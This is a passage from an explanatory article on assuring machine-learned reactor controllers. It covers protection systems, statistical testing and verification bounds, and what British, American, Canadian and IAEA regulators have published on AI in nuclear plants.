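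The protection system responds the same way whether a bad command came from a requirement error, a software defect or a coverage gap, and it has no learned parts that could share the network's weaknesses. But it works only if the error affects something the system measures and the measurement is correct. No instrument directly measures shutdown margin, for instance. A controller that dilutes the boron in the coolant too much can use up the margin while power and temperature stay normal, because the rod controller keeps inserting rods to compensate.

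Inputs shared between the control and protection systems can dominate the risk even if they rarely cause both to fail. Suppose controller errors bring the plant to a limit once every two years, and the protection system fails on one demand in 100,000. If the two are independent, the probability of an unprotected event is 5 in a million per year. If one in a thousand of those errors instead comes from a false reading that also keeps the protection system from responding, that adds 500 in a million per year, a hundred times the original figure. More reliable protection hardware wouldn't reduce this added risk.

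As explained earlier, risk rises in proportion to the frequency of demands. Shutdowns also have drawbacks. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so cooling has to continue. The equipment goes through another temperature cycle, the grid loses a power station, and xenon can delay the restart by a day. Nine false alarms a year might be acceptable if each one only hands control to a conventional controller, but if each one shuts the reactor down, the owner will soon want the threshold raised or the detector switched off. It seems sensible to reserve shutdown for breaches of the fixed limits and give the other guards a milder response.

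### How long an operator needs

Whether an operator can rescue the plant depends mostly on how fast the fault develops. In the example of unwanted dilution, 10 kilograms of water per second adds about 0.00024 to reactivity each minute, which would use up a shutdown margin of 0.01 in roughly 40 minutes. An operator who notices after ten minutes has about half an hour to stop a pump, which should be plenty. A rod error leaves much less time. At Arkansas Nuclear One, power and pressure rose within about 40 seconds, whereas the slowest Turkey Point crew in a simulator took more than three minutes to start its equipment by hand.

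Adelard separates noticing that something may be wrong from confirming an error, finding its cause and stopping the harm. Operators can save time by stopping the harm before they know the cause. But they must first decide that there is an error, which is harder with a learned controller because a sound early move against xenon can look like a mistake. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat operators' awareness of the plant's situation as a key influence on their reliability, and built a model that predicts awareness scores with an average error of about 14 per cent. Such a score could warn that a crew is losing track of the situation, but it doesn't measure how long the crew would need to take over.

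Requiring an operator to approve every command doesn't solve this. Adelard considers it the most realistic form of oversight for AI in nuclear plants, but possibly unsuitable for quick decisions. A boron controller that decides every ten minutes would need 48 approvals in an eight-hour shift. On familiar demand, Beja-Battais and colleagues' filter rejected 1.6 per cent of commands, which would be an average of less than one per shift. Most operators would get used to pressing "yes". In small reactors with few staff, or where one crew monitors several units remotely, the operator may be looking at another screen when a command should be rejected.

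### What passive safety adds

Developers of small reactors also point to *passive safety*, which relies on physical effects such as thermal expansion and natural circulation and needs no pump, signal or operator. A small core produces less heat after shutdown and has more surface for its volume, so the heat can escape more easily. In many designs, reactivity also falls as the core gets hotter, which reduces power automatically.

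A test on a real reactor supports this. In April 1986, engineers at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, the plant modeled in NAMAC's simulator, cut power to the coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power and automatic shutdown was disabled. The core heated up, reactivity fell, and power dropped with no damage to the fuel. So a controller that mismanages the pumps of such a reactor may well do no lasting harm.

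But in that test nobody withdrew a control rod. If a controller adds reactivity ρ, and each degree of heating removes an amount α, the core has to warm by about

$$\Delta T = \frac{\rho}{\alpha}$$

before the two cancel. With α at 0.00003 per degree, an addition of 0.002 means about 67 degrees and an addition of 0.006 means 200. The first may be harmless and the second may not, so the protection depends on how much reactivity the controller can add, and how quickly. A mechanical stop that limits the travel of a rod or control drum would therefore do more for this argument than a better-trained network. The feedback also works in reverse: a controller that overcools the core raises its reactivity.

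Passive features also depend on domain assumptions, for example that a heat path is clear or that the core starts from a state the designers analysed. A blocked air duct could stay hidden just as the empty pipes in Palo Verde's pumped system did, because the duct isn't needed until something else has gone wrong.

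## What can be proved before operation, and what regulators ask for

Guards and passive features limit the harm a bad controller can do, but a plant's owner still has to argue that the whole system is safe before operation begins. Testing and mathematical proof can both support that argument, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Tens of thousands of tests without a failure

Suppose a program fails with probability q each time it has to act. Engineers call each such occasion a *demand*. If demands are independent, the chance that the program gets through N of them without a failure is (1 − q)^N. Testers pick a small number α and look for the N at which a program that bad would have only a chance of α of passing:

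$$(1-q)^N = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Claiming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence means setting q = 0.0001 and α = 0.01. The number of demands the program must then handle without failure is N = ln α / ln(1 − q) = 4.60517/0.000100005, or 46,050 after rounding up. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands, or more often, would pass this test at most one time in a hundred. The 99 per cent is therefore the test's minimum chance of rejecting such a program, not the probability that a program that passes meets the target. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) starts from the same equation.

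Good programs can fail the test too. A program that fails on 1 demand in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 46,050 tests. After a failure, testers of protection software correct the program and start the tests again from zero. Correcting a network usually means retraining it.

For small q and 95 per cent confidence, the equation reduces to the *rule of three*. Since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, N successes and no failures give an upper bound of about 3/N. If a boron controller completes 500 simulated two-day runs without breaking the axial-offset limit, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent per run. A year has about 180 two-day periods, so this result is still compatible with about one breach a year. Only a simulator can supply 46,050 such runs, which would represent 252 years of operation.

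Nuclear engineers have used statistical testing on conventional software. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, in England, was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a reactor protection system that was licensed on qualitative arguments, although the utility also volunteered a statistical demonstration. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports that EDF Energy uses such methods in its British plants.

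All of this suits protection systems better than controllers. A protection system responds to separate events and normally resets after each one, so its tests can be independent. But a controller runs continuously, and the xenon from one night affects the next morning. Testers can start each run afresh, as in the example, or count hours instead of demands. If a controller runs for T hours without a failure, its failure rate is below ln(1/α)/T with confidence 1 − α. Claiming less than one failure in 10,000 hours at 99 per cent confidence therefore requires about 46,000 failure-free hours, or just over five years.

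### Drawing the tests as operation will draw them

The equation also assumes that each kind of demand is as common in the tests as in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what happens when it isn't. If a share p_i of real demands belongs to class i, and testers ran n_i tests of that class without a failure, the probability of failure per demand is at most about

$$\max_i \left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right) \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

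In their example, 3,000 tests cover five classes of demand, but one class gets only six tests because it is expected to make up just 0.2 per cent of demands. If that share is right, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the class turns out to make up 10.2 per cent of demands, the bound rises to about 4 per cent, 40 times as high. This is because six successes are compatible with a failure rate of 39 per cent within that class, and 39 per cent of 10.2 per cent is about 4 per cent. The formula gives a more cautious bound of 5.1 per cent.

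Relatively few extra tests can fix this. With 300 more tests of the rare class, the bound only slightly more than doubles. With 300 more tests of every class, the original bound still holds for any shift of up to ten percentage points.

But testers can add tests only for classes they have thought of. If a class has no tests (n_i = 0), the program might fail on every demand of that class, so the tests can't show that the overall failure probability is below p_i. Suppose one two-day run in a hundred brings a reversal of demand at short notice, and the tests contain none. Then 46,050 successes can't rule out a failure probability of 1 per cent, which is a hundred times the claim. When the same generator produces the training and test data, a coverage gap in the training data also appears in the tests.

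The method needs a reliable way to tell whether a test has failed, and a false assumption can make that judgment wrong. Failures are easy to identify for a protection system, because every simulated accident should shut the reactor down. But if the simulator is built on the same false assumption as the controller, as with the detector behind cold water, it counts unsafe runs as successes, and running more tests repeats the mistake.

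Bishop and Povyakalo show that the same bound works if testers count how often each segment of the code has run, instead of counting by class of demand. This helps with a conventional program, where a rarely used branch may contain an undetected defect. The counts reveal very little about a neural network, because nearly every input passes through the same multiplications.

### What a proof about a network covers

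A test checks one input at a time. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a stated property holds for every input in a given region. The tiny network from the discussion of extrapolation, which estimates extra xenon from the hours t since a power reduction, is small enough to check by hand:

$$f(t) = 9.5\,\max(0,\,t) - 5.5\,\max(0,\,t-2)$$

The property to prove is that the output stays between 0 and 30 for every t from 0 to 4. A quick method bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 38 and the second between 0 and 11, so the output lies between −11 and 38. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The verifier therefore splits the region at t = 2, where the second term switches on. The output is 9.5t up to that point, where it reaches 19, and 4t + 11 after it, reaching 27 at t = 4. Each piece is a straight line, so its lowest and highest values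 are at its ends, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of t.

If the engineers extend the region to 12 hours, the second line rises to 59 and the verifier reports t = 12 as a counterexample. No test between 0 and 4 hours could have revealed this bad extrapolation. A proof also doesn't require an estimate of how often each state occurs, so it usefully complements statistical testing.

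Verification gets harder as networks grow, because a network with k ReLU units can have up to 2^k combinations of units switched on and off, or about 10^30 for 100 units. Verifiers rule out most of these combinations without checking each one, but the computation required still limits which networks and input regions they can handle. With 52 inputs, a region defined by a range for each input also contains many physically impossible states, and a counterexample may be one of them. Engineers can exclude impossible states, but they then have to specify which ones are impossible, which adds an assumption about the plant.

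A limit on the network's output is also less than engineers really want, which is a proof that the plant stays safe under the network's control. For that, the verifier has to include a model of the plant. Take the earlier example in which correct control removes a tenth of the axial-offset deviation d at each step. Suppose a verifier proves that, anywhere within the five-point limit, the network's error adds at most 0.4 points. Then

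$$|d_{t+1}| \le 0.9 \times 5 + 0.4 = 4.9$$

and the deviation never leaves the band, however long the controller runs. The network whose errors grew with the deviation fails this check, because its error at the limit is 1.1 points and takes the deviation to 5.6. For these two networks, the proof separates what a test on the expert's own states could not.

The result depends on the figure 0.9. If boron is weaker late in the fuel cycle and correct control removes only a twentieth of the deviation per step, the sum is 0.95 × 5 + 0.4, or 5.15, which is above 5, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof is still valid, but its model no longer matches the plant. A proof can also miss a hazard if the property it checks is incomplete. For example, proving that the offset stays within its band does not rule out a hot spot on one side of the core. A proof also applies only to the exact weights used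 in it, so rounding them to 8 bits for plant hardware requires a new proof.

The plant part is hard to prove, as the terminal sets behind safety filters show. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* checked two of these sets only at sample points, and Beja-Battais and colleagues could not compute one for their reactor model. The evidence on learned reactor controllers described earlier comes from simulation, not from proofs of this kind.

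### Production excellence and independent checks

Regulators also want to know how a program was developed. According to a report on the website of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), it is widely accepted that a safety assessment must consider the quality of specification, design and coding as well as the verification and testing of the finished code.

British practice splits the case into two "legs". *Production excellence* covers the work from first specification to final system. The developers have to show design practice that meets accepted standards, a modern quality management system, and a test programme that checks every function. For the second leg, *independent confidence-building measures*, people outside the production team check the finished software, how the developers produced it, and the test programme. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification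 of COTS devices in the UK*, adds that these checks should use different techniques from those used in production. The 5,000 tests at Sizewell B were part of the second leg.

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard also wrote, says the rules are open to interpretation even for ordinary software. On one reading, each leg should be enough on its own to show that the software is fit for purpose. On another, production excellence shows only that the process and its documents are good, and the independent leg has to show that the product is good. The choice matters a great deal for a learned controller. If each leg must suffice alone, no amount of independent testing makes up for weak evidence from production. On the second reading, nearly all the evidence has to come from the independent leg, because an excellent process reveals little about what a particular set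 of weights will do. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide its inspectors use, made no technical changes from the previous issue, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

Adelard argues in its 2026 report that AI makes both legs harder to establish. Good practice is hard to define because AI development is experimental and any definition may soon be out of date. Even an agreed standard would give less assurance than it does for conventional code, where each stage of development catches faults from the stage before because a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design into the program. Nobody can trace a requirement into a network's weights. The independent leg for the trained network is therefore often limited to black-box testing, which Adelard doubts can cover the inputs.

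The argument is strongest for systems that read images or text. Adelard says, for instance, that a person has to define or judge the right answer in most test cases, which makes very large test programmes impractical. This objection mostly does not apply to the controllers discussed here, because a reactor simulator can check automatically whether the axial offset stayed within its limit. Formal verification could also contribute to the independent leg, at least for small networks. The rules call for a "searching analysis of the final system", and ONR's 2021 report lists static analysis, model checking and simulation among the possible tools but does not establish which would be enough.

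Adelard is firmer about networks that keep learning after installation. Their owners would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The developers of ACORN, the Idaho microreactor controller whose models update online, would have to answer this objection. A fixed network avoids it until the first update, when its developers would probably have to validate the whole model again. Doing so for a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take another 46,050 tests.

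### Three principles for the data

Training data serve much of the purpose of a specification, so Adelard wants the safety case to justify them under three principles. It adapts these from the older problem of using a product's operating history as evidence that it is safe.

- *Relevance* means that the data fit the intended application. The six-slice reactor model, for example, gives relevant data about axial offset but not about a misplaced rod on one side.
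- *Integrity* means that the data are trustworthy and of high quality. The false "no movement" labels from an expert that ran out of time would cast doubt on any claim based on them.
- *Sufficiency and completeness* mean that there are enough data to train and test the network, and that they cover the region where it has to work. Thousands of daily power cycles without one sudden reversal may be sufficient in number and still incomplete.

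The principles break "the data are good" into separate claims that a reviewer can challenge, but they don't define how much is enough. Coverage measures can help with the third, but Adelard accepts that no data set will be perfect and that most will lack some events the system later encounters. Adelard recommends further research on how to apply the principles to training and test data, so a developer who follows them today still has to persuade the regulator case by case.

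### What the other regulators and the IAEA have published

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out shared principles. According to its disclaimer, the document contains no requirements or guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators would not bind the others.

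The paper sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the system has. In the most demanding category, a failure could significantly affect safety, and people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect. The paper's example is control and protection algorithms optimised by AI. For such systems, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to contain its failures. The three regulators also advise using the simplest technology that can perform the task, and say that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component within a system is to fail.

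The regulators' last statement probably reflects a lack of confidence in the conditions behind the arithmetic above, especially the condition that the tests resemble operation. Engineers can partly make up for doubtful tests of conventional software by studying its design, but a network gives them much less to study. Taken literally, the statement would conflict with the arithmetic, because the equation for N doesn't depend on how a program works, and a network can pass 46,050 tests as well as any other program can.

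Nuclear software standards do not fill the gap either. The paper uses IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2, two standards for computers in nuclear safety systems, as a starting point. But it says that existing standards were not written with AI in mind, that nuclear standards did not yet give enough assurance for AI in high-consequence uses, and that agreed nuclear standards for AI were unlikely in the near future. It therefore says developers should identify which parts of the old standards apply and find other ways to control the remaining risk. That assessment is two years old, and a later revision of either standard could have made it out of date. Adelard lists newer documents on AI and functional safety from outside the nuclear field, including one for road vehicles.

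The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI, NR-T-1.26, calls regulatory requirements in this area "nascent". The report does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states. It favours a *graded approach*, in which oversight becomes stricter as the risk rises, and says that explainability usually takes priority over accuracy in safety-critical uses. It adds that if a safety-significant AI system relies on an instrument that used to matter little, the plant may have to give that instrument a higher safety classification.

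The IAEA report is not entirely consistent on reactor control. One passage says that an AI system for reactor control should operate under strict limits, which implies that such systems will exist. Another recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems "such as reactor control". Developers and opponents of AI reactor control could therefore both cite the report.

The report also describes a gradual route, in which the AI starts by advising, then acts under supervision, and finally runs alone if it has performed well. This would produce real operating data, but slowly. By the rule of three, a year of 180 two-day periods without a bad recommendation gives an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the chance of one in any period. While the AI only advises, people or another controller run the plant, so its advice is tested only in the states that their actions produce. The trial therefore doesn't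 show whether the network's own small errors would build up once it took over, which is how the boron controllers failed.

In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and judged in October 2024 that its existing framework is generally sufficient to accommodate AI. It found some areas where clarification or new guidance might help. Its web page, updated on November 5, 2026, still presents that assessment as the foundation for future work, although it now uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on language processing, and the American part focuses on sorting reports of plant events. The licence conversion that FedScoop reported concerned AI that drafts documents for people to review, and is separate from the 2024 principles paper.

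The NRC found its rules sufficient to allow an application, but there may be no learned controller that could satisfy them. The developer would need evidence that its controller does, and the principles paper that the NRC and its partners had published a month earlier explains why that evidence is hard to produce.

### Whether to accept such a controller at all

A learned controller in a high-consequence function needs a failure probability that is both very low and demonstrated. Adelard holds that an AI component can't currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. So nobody can justify using one where no other system can catch its failures. The Canadian, UK and US regulators take a milder position, saying that justification would be "very challenging" in some applications, though better verification methods may come in time.

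Those who would accept learned controllers in some roles assess the risk of the whole plant instead of the component alone. British operators must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so a reduction in risk elsewhere can count in favour of an imperfect network. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that handles hazardous material in a sealed glove box. The added risk to the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. Adelard considers AI particularly well suited to optimisation tasks, such as reducing temperature swings when power changes, provided the outputs stay in a region that is safe even if the network fails.

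This position is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing the controller needs. Suppose the plant is allowed one unprotected event in a million years, and its protection system fails on one demand in 100,000. The controller may then drive the plant to a limit once every ten years. By the rule of three, 30 simulated years without reaching a limit support that claim at 95 per cent confidence, whereas a controller that had to meet the target alone would need three million. Critics can reply that this calculation holds only if the controller and the protection system fail independently, which they would not do if both relied on the same false reading. The simulation also tests the controller only on events that someone has included in it.

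The benefit of using AI needs evidence too. Adelard warns that AI is hard to justify if a conventional system can do the job adequately and reliably. This is a problem for the boron controller, because its expert needs at most about a minute for a search and decisions fall ten minutes apart. A plant that could install a comparable workstation would hardly need the network's speed. Supporters can answer that existing plant computers are much weaker, and that the fair comparison is with the operators who do this work today. That comparison wouldn't need very many runs. If operators break the offset limit in one run out of a hundred, 299 runs without a breach would show at 95 per cent confidence that the controller does better, as long as the runs resemble operation. The published tests compare the network only with the expert. The safety filter also relies on that expert as its fallback, so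 a better expert would make the network safer but weaken the case for installing it.
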